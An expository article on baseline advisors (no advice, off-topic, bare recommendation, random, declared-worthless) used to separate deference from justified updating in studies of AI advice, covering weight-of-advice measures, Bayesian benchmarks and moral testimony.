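# Scripted and random advisors as baselines for measuring AI social influence

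## What a baseline advisor is and why agreement with an AI is hard to interpret

A baseline advisor is a deliberately limited advisor, or no advisor at all, that experimenters use as a comparison to measure the effect of the advisor they want to study. It might choose its recommendation at random, recite words written in advance, chat about an unrelated subject, or stay silent. Psychologists have long used baseline advisors to study how people influence one another. Researchers now use them to study AI social influence, meaning any change in a person's judgment, belief or action that comes from interacting with an AI system or from hearing what it supposedly recommends. They need the comparison because a person may move closer to an AI's answer for several reasons, and the movement looks the same whatever the reason.

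*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) describes a task, given to 89 people, that shows why agreement with an AI is hard to interpret. A participant looks at a rectangle of blue and orange pixels and marks on a slider how much of it is blue. A computer program marks its own estimate on a second slider, then the participant answers again. Suppose the participant first says 40% blue, the program says 60%, and the participant settles on 48%.

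At least five causes could produce those eight points. First, the program's figure may be good evidence, since software can count pixels and people can only guess. Second, the participant may trust machines in general and follow this one without asking how good it is. In *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, Darrah, Cheung and colleagues isolated something close to this by showing people identical advice and changing only the label. People discounted the advice less if they believed that an algorithm had at least partly produced it. Third, the participant may want to conform or feel that it would be rude to ignore a suggestion. Fourth, the figure may act as an anchor, since a number can pull a later estimate toward it even when people know the number is arbitrary. Fifth, the participant may have doubted the 40 from the start and had second thoughts.

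Some of this movement is deference, where people move towards a recommendation because the advisor made it rather than because of their own assessment of the reasons. Some of it may be justified updating, which means changing a judgment by as much as the evidence warrants, including the evidence that a reliable advisor disagrees. Someone who defers to an accurate program without thinking may still reach the judgment that careful reasoning would have produced.

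### The judge-advisor procedure and the weight of advice

The pixel task follows a procedure called the judge-advisor system. Sniezek and Buckley introduced it in 1995 to study advice separately from ordinary group discussion, where everyone has the same role (Treffenstädt, 2017, *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*). One person, the judge, gives a first answer alone, then sees an advisor's answer, then gives a final answer for which the judge alone is responsible. In many of these studies, the "advisor" is only a series of numbers on a screen, generated by a computer or taken from earlier participants. Replacing a human advisor with a machine therefore required little change.

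For numerical answers, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

In the pixel example this is (48 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 8/20 = 0.4. A person who ignores the advice scores 0, one who moves halfway toward it scores 0.5, and one who adopts it scores 1.

The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first answer, because the denominator is zero. In that case, a person who keeps their answer is also following the advisor. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of how patients with schizophrenia take advice, dropped 2.33% of answers for this reason. People also sometimes move away from the advice, which gives a negative value. Researchers typically record negative values as zero, which raises the average.

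*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) gives the best summary of typical values, combining 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved their estimates 39% of the way to the advice. That is less than the 50% that would average two independent and equally good estimates, a shortfall psychologists call egocentric discounting. The description of the advisor mattered most. People moved 48% of the way when it suggested high-quality advice, 37% when it was neutral and 32% when it suggested low quality. The true averages may be somewhat lower, because the analysis found signs that studies with small effects had gone unpublished. Even so, people gave a good deal of weight to advisors they had some reason to think poor, and the average alone cannot show whether they did so from residual trust, anchoring or politeness.

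Weights for AI advice are in the same range. In the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), the mean weight was 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. However, a regression that pooled all the rounds put the human expert's weight at 0.55, because pooling gives more influence to rounds in which the advice was far from the first forecast.

A person's mean weight on advice can also differ from the weight they give it on any single question. Love and colleagues give the example of a person who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it completely the other 30%. The mean weight is 0.3, but this person never combines the advice with their own estimate. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, found a similar spread when students estimated the dates of historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. The mean weight was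 0.27, but only 20% of individual answers had weights from 0.4 to 0.6. Another 58% were at 0.3 or below, and 22% were at 0.7 or above.

Other tasks produce a different mix of responses to advice. Love and colleagues found that simple averaging best described most of their participants. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues found a similar pattern in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, which covers more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised.

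The mean weight people give to advice can hide differences in how they respond to two advisors. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) models advice taking in two steps. A person first chooses whether to decline, adopt or compromise, and only those who compromise then decide how far to move. In the paper's reanalysis of an earlier study, where people had given extra weight to algorithms, the effect was in the first step. More people adopted the algorithm's figure outright, but those who compromised did not move further towards it.

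### Informational and normative influence

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) divides social influence into two types. Informational influence is influence to accept what another person says as evidence about reality. Normative influence is influence to conform to another person's positive expectations, for instance to win approval or avoid ridicule. The two usually occur together, but either can occur alone. People may say things they don't believe in order to fit in, and they may accept an opponent's word as evidence without wanting to agree.

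Deutsch and Gerard tested the distinction by changing the social setting while keeping the false information the same. Their 101 students did an easy task, matching the lengths of lines, after hearing or seeing three other people's answers, which were unanimous and plainly wrong on most trials. In the face-to-face version, the three were confederates, people who work for the experimenter while posing as participants. In the anonymous version, partitions separated the students, and a hidden accomplice operated lights that supposedly showed the others' choices. A third version kept the partitions but promised theatre tickets to the groups with the fewest errors, which gave each student a reason to care about the group.

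Students who had not first written down their own answers made an average of 7.08 errors in the direction of the false answers when face to face, 5.92 behind partitions and 12.47 in the groups competing for tickets. In an earlier experiment of the same kind, people who judged the lines alone averaged fewer than one error. So some influence remained even when most of the social pressure was gone, and Deutsch and Gerard attributed much of what remained to information. The experiment did not fully separate the two, because some students did not realise that their answers were anonymous.

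An experimenter cannot assume that a chatbot's influence is purely informational. Deutsch and Gerard remarked that influence from a measuring or computing machine could hardly be normative "except in the most indirect sense", but later evidence is mixed. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) cites one experiment in which people did not significantly conform to a group of robots and another in which they did. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, conclude from earlier work that normative pressure from machines is generally weaker than from people but can grow as the machine becomes more humanlike. A chatbot that converses fluently and remembers what the user said is more humanlike than a measuring machine, so it may exert more of this pressure.

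### Why a competent advisor hides the cause

Many studies of AI advice ask people to choose between options, so there is no distance between answers to measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of reliance measures, describes two common substitutes. The agreement fraction is how often people's decisions match the AI's advice. The switch fraction is how often people change their first decision after seeing the advice.

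Agreement is the weaker of the two, because people and a good AI will often agree without any influence. Suppose a person and an AI independently give the same answer to 70 questions out of 100, and the person gives way on 6 of the other 30. Final agreement is 76%, but the person followed the AI in only a fifth of the cases where following was possible. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build this into their definition. Their reliance level is the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation given that it differs from the person's own:

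reliance = Pr(final decision = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer)

They also point out that a person may follow the AI on the right proportion of questions but still make poor decisions by following it on the wrong ones.

When an experiment doesn't record people's answers before they see the AI's advice, researchers can estimate those answers from a separate group that works without AI. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) measures how much the advice reduces disagreement with the AI, as a fraction of the disagreement in the unaided group. If 60% of unaided people disagree with the AI but only 30% of advised people do, the acceptance rate is (60 − 30)/60, or one half. An experimenter who looked only at the advised group would see 70% agreement and might credit all of it to the AI.

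Recording a participant's first answer solves only part of the problem. Deutsch and Gerard noted that when two people's perceptions conflict, each tends to re-examine their own. If the AI is usually right, a participant who rechecks the question and reasons well will move towards the correct answer, and therefore towards the AI's. The score rises just as it would if the participant had deferred to the AI.

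Yaniv's third experiment suggests how much people's own knowledge can contribute. The computer generated each piece of advice by adding a fixed number of years to the participant's first estimate or subtracting it, so that half the advice pointed towards the true date and half pointed away. Participants could not tell from the source which was which. The more knowledgeable half still gave more weight to advice that pointed towards the truth (0.33, 0.33 and 0.27 for near, intermediate and far advice) than to advice that pointed away (0.29, 0.23 and 0.18). Yaniv attributes this to people being able to recall more in support of the helpful figures. (Less knowledgeable participants showed the same difference for near and intermediate advice, but the reverse for far advice.) An accurate AI can therefore earn a higher weight of advice than an inaccurate one even if nobody trusts it more.

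Repeated questions also complicate interpretation. If people learn from the advice on early questions, their first answers to later ones are no longer independent of the advisor. *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) describes learning as a neglected advantage of taking advice.

High agreement doesn't prove that people have recognised competence, either. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which argued for an assigned answer. Without feedback on the correct answers, a consistently wrong assistant persuaded people 48% of the time and a consistently right one 38% of the time. With feedback, the rates were 21% and 67%. The questions were chosen for their difficulty, with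 average accuracy of 47% in a preliminary test, so participants had little knowledge they could use to resist. On such questions, a persuasion rate of around 40% is almost no evidence of whether people are tracking the quality of the advice.

Asking participants how much they trust an AI is not enough to show whether it influenced them. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats reliance as a behavior and trust as a state of mind, and people can have one without the other. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated AI advisors as more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but their final decisions about donating money were no different from those of people who received no advice.

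### The main baselines

Experimenters therefore change only the advisor. The table compares six baselines with a full AI advisor, which converses with the participant, recommends an answer and gives reasons for it.

| Baseline | Definition | What it holds constant | What it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | The participant answers, then answers again without hearing from any advisor. | The question and the chance to reconsider | The advisor and everything it contributes, including the disagreement |
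| Off-topic conversation | The participant talks to the same AI about something unrelated. This is a null advisor: present, but giving no advice on the matter. | Contact with the AI, time spent, any rapport | The recommendation and the reasons for it |
| Bare recommendation | The participant sees the AI's answer and nothing else, such as "The assistant recommends A." | The answer, its accuracy and its source | The reasons and the conversation |
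| Same arguments as plain text | The participant reads the AI's case as a fixed passage. | The answer and the reasons | The exchange, and also the AI as a source if the passage names no author |
| Random advice | Chance decides what the advisor recommends. | The form of the advice and its apparent source | Any connection between the recommendation and the right answer |
| Advice declared worthless | The participant sees a recommendation after learning that it carries no information. | Exposure to the number or option | The participant's grounds for treating it as evidence |

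An experimenter estimates the effect of a cause by comparing conditions that differ in it. If people move 0.40 of the way towards a full advisor's recommendation, but only 0.25 of the way when they see the recommendation alone, the reasons and the conversation together account for 0.15. To separate those two, the experimenter also needs the plain-text version, which gives the reasons without the conversation. The subtraction also assumes that the effects add up, and they may not. People may find an argument more convincing because they already trust its source, and then the movement can't be divided into fixed shares for the argument and the trust.

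The advice should be equally far from people's first answers in every condition being compared. In Yaniv's second experiment, knowledgeable participants gave a weight of 0.33 to near advice but only 0.17 to far advice. Other studies have found the opposite pattern or none, so an experimenter cannot correct for distance with a standard formula. If a random advisor's figures are farther from people's first answers than the real advisor's, some of the difference in weight may come from distance rather than trust.

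Random advice and advice declared worthless are easy to confuse because neither contains information about the right answer, but participants know this only in the second case. People who know that a number is arbitrary have no reason to move towards it, so any systematic shift towards it needs another explanation, such as anchoring. When a random advisor is labelled a capable AI, participants may have good reason to move towards its advice, and whether they move too far depends on what they could reasonably believe about the advisor beforehand.

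## How far a person ought to move when an AI disagrees

To call deference excessive, an experimenter needs to know how far the person should have moved. The experimenter can calculate this with Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief given new evidence, from how sure the person was beforehand and how reliable the person believes the advisor to be.

### Choosing between two options

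Suppose a person is 60% sure that the answer to a question is A rather than B, and an AI then recommends B. The person believes that the AI is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is correct. On that belief, the AI had an 80% chance of recommending B if B is correct and a 20% chance if A is correct, so the recommendation is four times as likely if B is correct.

Bayes' rule multiplies the person's earlier odds by this ratio, called the likelihood ratio. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) adopts this rule as its benchmark for rational users of AI.

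odds on A before the advice = 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5

odds on A after the advice = 1.5 × (0.20 / 0.80) = 0.375

confidence in A after the advice = 0.375 / (1 + 0.375) ≈ 27%

The person should now think B more likely and switch, even without hearing an argument for B. If the person instead believes the AI is right only half the time, the ratio is 0.50 / 0.50 = 1, and confidence in A stays at 60%.

In this simple case, people should switch whenever they believe the advisor's accuracy is higher than their own confidence. If someone is 90% sure of A and an AI they believe is right 80% of the time says "B", they should keep A, but their confidence should fall to 69%. An experiment that records only the final choice would miss that change. An advisor that is usually wrong is also informative. If the person believes the AI is right 30% of the time, hearing "B" should raise their confidence in A from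 60% to 78%.

Real systems are often better at recognising one answer than the other, so a person can't work out how far to move from an AI's overall accuracy alone. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, had people judge from photographs whether someone was over 21, then showed them an AI's verdict of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21". (DGP stands for data-generating process, here the way the AI arrives at its verdicts.) The AI was right 76% of the time overall, but it was right for about 83% of the people over 21 and 70% of those under. An "under" verdict was four times as likely for someone under 21 as for someone over, while an "over" verdict was only 2.75 times as likely for someone over 21 as for someone under. A person who is 60% sure that someone is over 21 should therefore drop to 27% after an "under" verdict, while a person who is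 60% sure that someone is under 21 should drop to 35% after an "over" verdict.

### Estimating a number

For numerical estimates, the standard is a weight of advice. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, derive it for a person and an advisor whose estimates scatter around the true value. They assume that the errors are normally distributed, that neither party leans too high or too low on average, and that one party's error gives no clue to the other's. If the person gives the advice a weight of w, the final answer is

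final answer = (1 − w) × first answer + w × advice

and its expected squared error is

(1 − w)² × own error variance + w² × advisor's error variance

The error variance is the average squared error, which is the square of the standard deviation. The best w makes the whole expression as small as possible. Setting its slope to zero gives

w = own error variance / (own error variance + advisor's error variance)

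If the person's errors have a standard deviation of 20 and the advisor's have a standard deviation of 10, the variances are 400 and 100, so the best weight on the advice is 400 / 500 = 0.8. In the pixel task, a participant who first said 40% blue and then saw the program's 60% should answer 56%. With these error sizes, the participant who stopped at 48% deferred too little. The combined answer has a standard deviation of about 8.9, slightly better than the advisor's 10, so the person shouldn't adopt the advice outright.

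The meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues found an average weight of 39%. Under the formula, that weight would be right for an advisor whose error variance is about 1.6 times the person's own, and too high for a much worse one.

People rarely know exactly how their errors compare with an advisor's. Bednarik and Schultze add a factor for misjudging this. Suppose the advisor's error variance is a quarter of the person's, as in the example, but the person thinks it is three quarters. The person will then give the advice a weight of 0.57 instead of 0.8. Yet the standard deviation of the final answer's error rises only from 8.9 to 10.3, still far below the 20 the person would have alone. A substantial error in weighting can thus reduce accuracy only slightly, and an experimenter who looks only at accuracy may not notice it.

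The formula assumes that the advice follows the truth with some noise, so it gives even a poor advisor a little weight. It doesn't apply to a number known to be random, which a person should ignore.

### When the person and the AI make the same mistakes

A person and an AI that look at the same badly lit photograph may both misjudge it for the same reason. Their errors are then correlated, and the simple formula no longer holds. Physicists have the same problem when they combine measurements that share a source of error. Nisius (2014), in *On the combination of correlated estimates of a physics observable*, gives the solution for two estimates. In terms of advice, with ρ for the correlation between the errors and SD for standard deviation, it is

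w = (own variance − ρ × own SD × advisor's SD) / (own variance + advisor's variance − 2ρ × own SD × advisor's SD)

If the person's errors have a standard deviation of 20 and the advisor's have one of 10, the best weight on the advice rises from 0.8 when their errors are uncorrelated to 0.875 at a correlation of 0.25 and 1.0 at 0.5. At 0.5 the person's own estimate adds nothing, so they should adopt the advice fully. At 0.8 the best weight is 1.33, so they should move past the advice. When errors are that similar, both estimates probably miss on the same side, and the less precise one misses by more. If the person said 40 and the advisor said 60, the truth is probably above 60.

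Correlation between the person's and the advisor's errors can reduce the weight the person should give the advice. If the advisor's errors have twice the standard deviation of the person's, the best weight falls from 0.2 at zero correlation to 0 at a correlation of 0.5.

The two-option calculation has the same weakness, because it treats the AI's verdict as fresh evidence. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) give the example of a doctor who doesn't realise that an AI's diagnosis already takes the key test results into account, and so counts those results twice. In their mathematical model, people who ignore the overlap can make worse decisions after seeing an informative recommendation if the AI is weak and its information overlaps moderately with theirs, whereas a perfect Bayesian could never lose by seeing it. The simulations in *Robust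 Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) show a similar effect: when the method of combining a person's estimate with an AI's must guard against uncertainty about how correlated their errors are, adding the AI's estimate helps less as that correlation rises.

An experimenter using either standard therefore has to know how often the person and the AI both get a question wrong. The experimenter can measure this by comparing the AI's answers with the person's unaided answers to the same questions.

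### Actual and believed reliability

In the first example, confidence fell to 27% because the person believed the AI was 80% accurate. The calculation did not use the AI's actual accuracy. A participant may therefore be right to follow even a random advisor if the experimenter has described it as a capable AI and the participant has no reason to doubt this.

Rastogi and colleagues had online workers predict whether students would pass a class. They told the workers that an AI was 85% accurate and chose practice questions that matched this figure, but on the main questions its accuracy was only about 60%. Workers who saw the AI's predictions did better than unaided workers where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong. Rastogi and colleagues took the worse performance as evidence of anchoring bias. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, objects that the workers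 could have avoided the loss only by ignoring an AI they had good reason to trust. The objection is sound, but it leaves open how far participants should believe an experimenter, since someone who suspects a trick should discount the 85% figure.

Actual and believed reliability can vary separately, which gives four cases.

| | Participants believe the advisor is reliable | Participants believe the advisor is at chance |
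|---|---|---|
| The advisor is reliable | Following is justified and usually helps. Movement reflects trust, reasons, anchoring and recognition of a right answer, all mixed together. | Participants have no reason to trust the advice. Movement reflects anchoring, politeness, doubt about the description, or recognition of a right answer. |
| The advisor is random | Following may be justified, but it doesn't help. Movement reflects trust, anchoring and politeness, with no contribution from the advice being right more often than chance. | Participants have no reason to follow. Movement reflects anchoring, politeness or doubt about the description. |

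Comparing a reliable advisor with a random one, while participants believe the same about both, shows how much an advisor's influence depends on the advice being correct. Keeping the advice the same and changing what participants believe about its source shows the effect of the source's reputation. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, came close to the second comparison. They gave people identical advice, said it was 80% accurate, and attributed it either to a person or to an AI. People changed their answers more often for the AI when dating paintings, recognising cities or guessing incomes, and more often for the human when detecting sarcasm. This matched their opinions of who was better at each task, with 80% favouring humans for sarcasm and between 62% and 67% favouring AI for the others.

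None of the four cases is enough by itself to identify excessive deference. The experimenter must also know how far the participant's belief about the advisor justified moving, and subtract that from how far the participant actually moved.

### Whether the separation requires a random or null advisor

One might argue that only a random or null advisor can separate deference from justified updating. The argument has four premises:

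1. When a competent AI changes someone's mind, the change may come from deference or from a sound assessment of the evidence.
2. A random recommendation contains no evidence, so moving toward it is never justified.
3. An experimenter can measure movement toward a random advisor and subtract it from movement toward a competent one to find the justified part.
4. No other design can separate the two.

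A competent AI does mix together the causes of a person's movement, but moving toward random advice is unjustified only if participants know, or should have worked out, that the advisor is random. With feedback, they can work this out quickly. Suppose a participant is deciding whether an advisor is 80% accurate or is guessing between two answers. If it gets 5 of the first 10 questions right, the evidence favours guessing by about 9 to 1. If it gets 20 of the first 40 right, the evidence favours guessing by about 7,500 to 1, and continuing to defer is unjustified. Without feedback, a participant may never find out. In the drone-strike experiments, the AI disagrees with participants at random, so it also matters there whether participants knew this or should have worked it out.

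The subtraction in the third premise works only if participants think equally well of both advisors. They may not, because a random advisor disagrees with them more often. Suppose a participant and an advisor are each 80% accurate on two-option questions, with independent errors. They will disagree on 32% of the questions, while a random advisor will disagree with the participant on 50%. A participant with some confidence in their own answers can reasonably infer that the random advisor is worse and start to discount it. Even if participants think equally well of both advisors, the subtraction would remove the justified response to a trusted advisor along with any excess.

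Unlike other designs, random advice leaves the direction of the advice to chance, so a participant's own second thoughts can't systematically point the same way. Suppose people change 25% of their answers when a random advisor disagrees and 5% when it agrees. The effect of the disagreement is then 20 percentage points. The same comparison would be misleading with a competent advisor, because it disagrees most often when participants are wrong, and participants who are wrong may be more likely to have second thoughts anyway. When the answers are numbers, chance should decide whether the advice is above or below the person's first answer, as in Yaniv's experiment, where the computer added or subtracted a fixed number of years. Advice drawn at random from 0 to 100 would usually be higher than a first answer of 10, but the person may well have revised that answer upward without any advice.

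A null advisor is less useful for this purpose. It never disagrees, so it cannot show whether people respond too strongly to disagreement.

Experimenters can detect excessive deference without a random advisor. If they know what participants believe about a competent advisor, they can calculate how far participants should move and compare that with how far they do. Using a random advisor isn't sufficient to detect excessive deference when participants believe that the advisor is competent.

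### Measuring what people believe about the advisor

The simplest way to set people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy is to tell them how accurate it is, but they may not absorb the number. In the experiment by Kovach and colleagues, about half of the 377 participants learned that the AI was right about 76% of the time and saw its rates of correct verdicts again in each of 160 rounds. The rest learned nothing about its accuracy. Afterwards, the informed group estimated the AI's accuracy at 68.2% on average and the uninformed group at 67.0%, and the two groups had revised their answers in much the same way. The gap between stated and believed accuracy matters because it changes how far a person should move. Someone who is 60% sure of an answer should drop to 32% when an advisor they believe is 76% accurate disagrees, but only to 42% if they believe it is 67% accurate.

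People also bring expectations with them, as in the study by Vodrahalli and colleagues. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* found that users carry beliefs about an AI from one task to the next.

Experimenters can instead ask people how accurate they think the AI is. One overall figure may not be enough. In the face-judging experiment, "under 21" verdicts were right 80% of the time and "over 21" verdicts 73%, but both groups believed that the "over" verdicts were more accurate. The timing of the question is also a problem. People asked at the end may work backwards from how often they followed the AI, while asking at the start may make them more alert to its mistakes.

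Once beliefs are known, or assumed, the experimenter can compare behaviour with Bayes' rule. A single average isn't enough for this. In the results of Kovach and colleagues, the same people, on average, moved too far when they were nearly certain and not far enough when they were unsure. Among people who thought there was at most a 10% chance that the person in the photograph was over 21, the average estimate rose from 2.5% to 31.8% after the AI's "over" verdict. Bayes' rule with the AI's real rates gives about 7%. People who began between 40% and 50% rose by only 8 percentage points, while the rule gives a rise of about 24.

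A different model, weighted inertial updating, fits these averages much better. It assumes that people treat "more likely over 21" as a claim that the probability is at least 50%. People who already agree don't move, while those who disagree move part of the way to 50%. The best fit to the data was 56% of the way. This model captured 91% of the predictable variation in the average responses, compared with 42% for a flexible version of Bayes' rule. But the paper estimates that the Bayesian version describes about a third of individuals better than a related form of inertial updating does.

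The large jumps were not necessarily excessive deference. Participants' first answers fell on the correct side of 50% only 62% of the time, so many who reported near certainty were probably overconfident, and becoming less certain can be an improvement. Kovach and colleagues also point out that when people don't know how an AI produces its recommendations, there is no single correct Bayesian answer, because different assumptions about the AI justify different revisions.

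Guo and colleagues avoid having to measure beliefs by measuring how much people's mistakes worsen their results. They object to defining appropriate reliance, as is common, as following an AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, because nobody can know in advance which it will be. They instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and picks whichever answer, the person's or the AI's, is more likely to turn out well. They divide the shortfall into reliance loss, from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, from following it on the wrong questions.

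Guo and colleagues applied their method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues on multiple-choice questions from a law-school admission test. People followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but correcting the rate alone would have gained them little, because most of the shortfall was discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues also note that if both the person and the AI are guessing, every level of reliance scores equally badly. In that case, high deference to a random advisor doesn't lower the score, however excessive it looks. But their method uses the AI's actual performance, so it measures harm to the decision and can't show whether a misinformed participant behaved reasonably.

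### When deference is rational

Philosophers draw a similar distinction between deferring to a source and weighing its reasons. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) gives two examples. When a physicist tells us that there are more than four phases of matter, we defer, believing it because the physicist seems to know. When a friend points out that a downhill mountain bike would be slow and uncomfortable for a flat commute, we can see for ourselves that the friend is right. Deference is rational only while we have grounds to think the source credible, but good reasons can rationally persuade us even when they come from someone we don't trust.

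A person may change their mind partly because of the friend's reasons and partly because the friend is usually right. Philosophers call this partial deference, though they disagree about whether "deference" should cover such cases or only those in which the source's word completely overrides a person's own reasons. The Bayesian standard usually supports partial deference, as with the weight of 0.8, but it supports fully adopting the advisor's view when the person's own view adds nothing to it.

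### Why moral deference seems worse

Hills (2013) writes in *Moral Testimony* that nobody disputes that it is usually fine to take a friend's word on whether animals can suffer. But many philosophers find it odd or even improper to take the friend's word that eating animals is wrong without asking why. In *Why don't we trust Moral Testimony?*, Andow found experimentally that people in general also judge moral and factual testimony differently.

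People feel they should think a moral question through for themselves. Hills thinks the difficulty of finding reliable moral advisors can't fully explain this, because doubts about moral reliability apply equally to one's own judgment.

Hills argues that deference can provide moral knowledge but not moral understanding. A person who understands why something is wrong can follow an explanation of it, explain it in their own words, and work out what to do in similar cases. People acquire these abilities through practice. Understanding also affects the moral worth of an action. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone said it was right does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right. In an earlier article, *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Hills argued that mature adults have strong reasons to think about moral questions themselves and that refusing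 to do so is unacceptable. Hills is milder in the 2013 paper, describing deference as less than ideal but allowing that people with poor moral judgment may do better to follow someone else's.

Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, argues that there is nothing special about moral deference. People often ask for moral advice. For example, a couple planning a wedding may ask a friend whether it would be fair to request more money from the richer set of parents. They have good reason to trust the friend, who has no stake in the answer. Some people are also better than others at noticing unfairness or bullying, as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays. Sliwa thinks the troubling examples are troubling for other reasons. Someone who phones a friend to ask whether to ruin an expensive suit to save a drowning child is alarming because they didn't already know the answer. Sliwa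 also thinks nobody should defer about eating meat, because the question is so controversial that it is hard to tell who is reliable.

Hills accepts that this explains part of the oddity but doubts that it explains all of it. Even if understanding matters as much as Hills believes, turning down good advice doesn't provide it. *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a philosophy blog post, similarly argues that relying on testimony may be less than ideal, but we aren't necessarily better off ignoring it. Advice can also lead to understanding when it includes more than a verdict. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can provide moral understanding when speaker and listener cooperate and the listener does not merely defer.

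Landes and colleagues consider moral deference to a chatbot especially inappropriate, because a language model produces likely sequences of words without any concern for truth or other values. This objection is weaker than it sounds, since people are right to rely on thermometers, which have no concern for truth either. The Bayesian calculation depends on whether the system's moral verdicts are reliable, and Sliwa's point about controversial questions suggests that this is often hard to establish.

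*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral questions may have no single objectively correct answer. In such cases, calling an advisor "80% accurate" has no clear meaning, and neither Bayes' rule nor the best weight on advice can determine how far a person should move. An experimenter can still test whether people moved because of the reasons they heard, as the moral-advice experiments do by removing the reasons or replacing them with absurd ones.

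## Advisors that answer at random

The American sociologist Harold Garfinkel described an early random advisor in a 1959 conference paper, later published in full as *Common Sense Knowledge of Social Structures (1959)* (Garfinkel, 2019). Ten undergraduates took part in what they believed was a psychiatry department's study of new ways to advise people on personal problems. Each described a problem to a "student counselor" in the next room, then asked at least ten yes-or-no questions over an intercom. After each answer, the student unplugged the intercom and recorded comments. The answers, half yes and half no, had been chosen in advance using a table of random numbers, and students who asked the same number of questions heard the same series.

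All the students got through the questions and summed up the advice without trouble. The counsellor told one physics student with poor grades that he could get his degree and improve his study habits, then contradicted both answers a few questions later. The student took the overall advice to be that he should leave university and take a commission in the air force. When answers conflicted, students assumed that the counsellor had learned more or changed his mind, or that they had phrased the question badly. Some suspected a trick, but their suspicion faded when the answers made sense, and it was least likely to last when the answers matched what they already thought.

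Garfinkel wanted to show how people find patterns in what they hear, and did not measure influence. He had no comparison group and did not record what the students had planned to do beforehand. The students' own questions also supplied all the content of the "advice". One student asked whether he should come to school every evening to study, heard "no", and reported that the counsellor had told him not to. Still, the students made sense of answers that had nothing to do with their questions, so an experimenter can't count on participants to notice that an advisor is random.

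### What chance can decide

Later experimenters have randomized different parts of the advice. Which part they randomize affects how often the advice is right, how often it disagrees with the participant, and how competent the advisor appears.

The simplest method is to randomise the answer itself. With two options, the advice is right half the time and disagrees with the participant half the time, however good the participant is. With four, it is right a quarter of the time and disagrees three quarters of the time.

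A second method is to wait for the participant's first answer and let chance decide whether the advisor agrees. This gives the experimenter control over the number of disagreements, which are the cases that reveal most about influence. But the accuracy of the advice now depends on the accuracy of the participant. With two options,

advice accuracy = own accuracy × rate of agreement + (1 − own accuracy) × rate of disagreement

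Suppose participants' first answers are right 72.1% of the time. If the advisor disagrees on half the trials, its advice is right 0.721 × 0.5 + 0.279 × 0.5 = 50% of the time. If it disagrees on 75% of trials, its advice is right 0.721 × 0.25 + 0.279 × 0.75 ≈ 39% of the time. The advice is then informative to someone who sees nothing else, because they could do the opposite and be right 61% of the time. Participants, who already know their own first answer, still learn nothing from it, because the advisor is as likely to disagree when they are right as when they are wrong. Whether the advisor agrees or disagrees, the chance that their first answer is right stays at 72.1%.

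Participants may nevertheless take frequent disagreement as a sign of a poor advisor. In the nine experiments of *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024), 360 people got to know pairs of computerised advisors and then chose which to consult. People who received no feedback tended to prefer advisors who usually agreed with them, but when people who received feedback had to choose between an accurate advisor and one who usually agreed with them, they overwhelmingly chose the accurate one. An experimenter who raises the rate of disagreement to collect more useful trials therefore also makes the advisor look worse. An advisor that disagreed 75% of the time would look very strange, since even an independent advisor that was always wrong would disagree with these participants only 72.1% of the time.

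Experimenters can also randomize whether the advice is correct. In *Human preferences toward algorithmic advice in a word association task*, half the advice was high quality and half was low quality, in random order. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, compared accurate with faulty AI answers to reasoning problems. The faulty answers lowered people's accuracy even in a study that paid them for each correct answer and gave them feedback. Feedback therefore doesn't always protect people as well as it did in the experiment by Jones and colleagues.

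For two-option questions at even odds, these three methods are equivalent. The advice is right half the time, and it disagrees with the participant half the time whether the participant is right or wrong. The methods differ when there are more options. With four options and the same 72.1% participant accuracy, an advisor that agrees half the time and otherwise picks one of the other three options at random is right 41% of the time. An advisor that picks any of the four at random is right 25% of the time.

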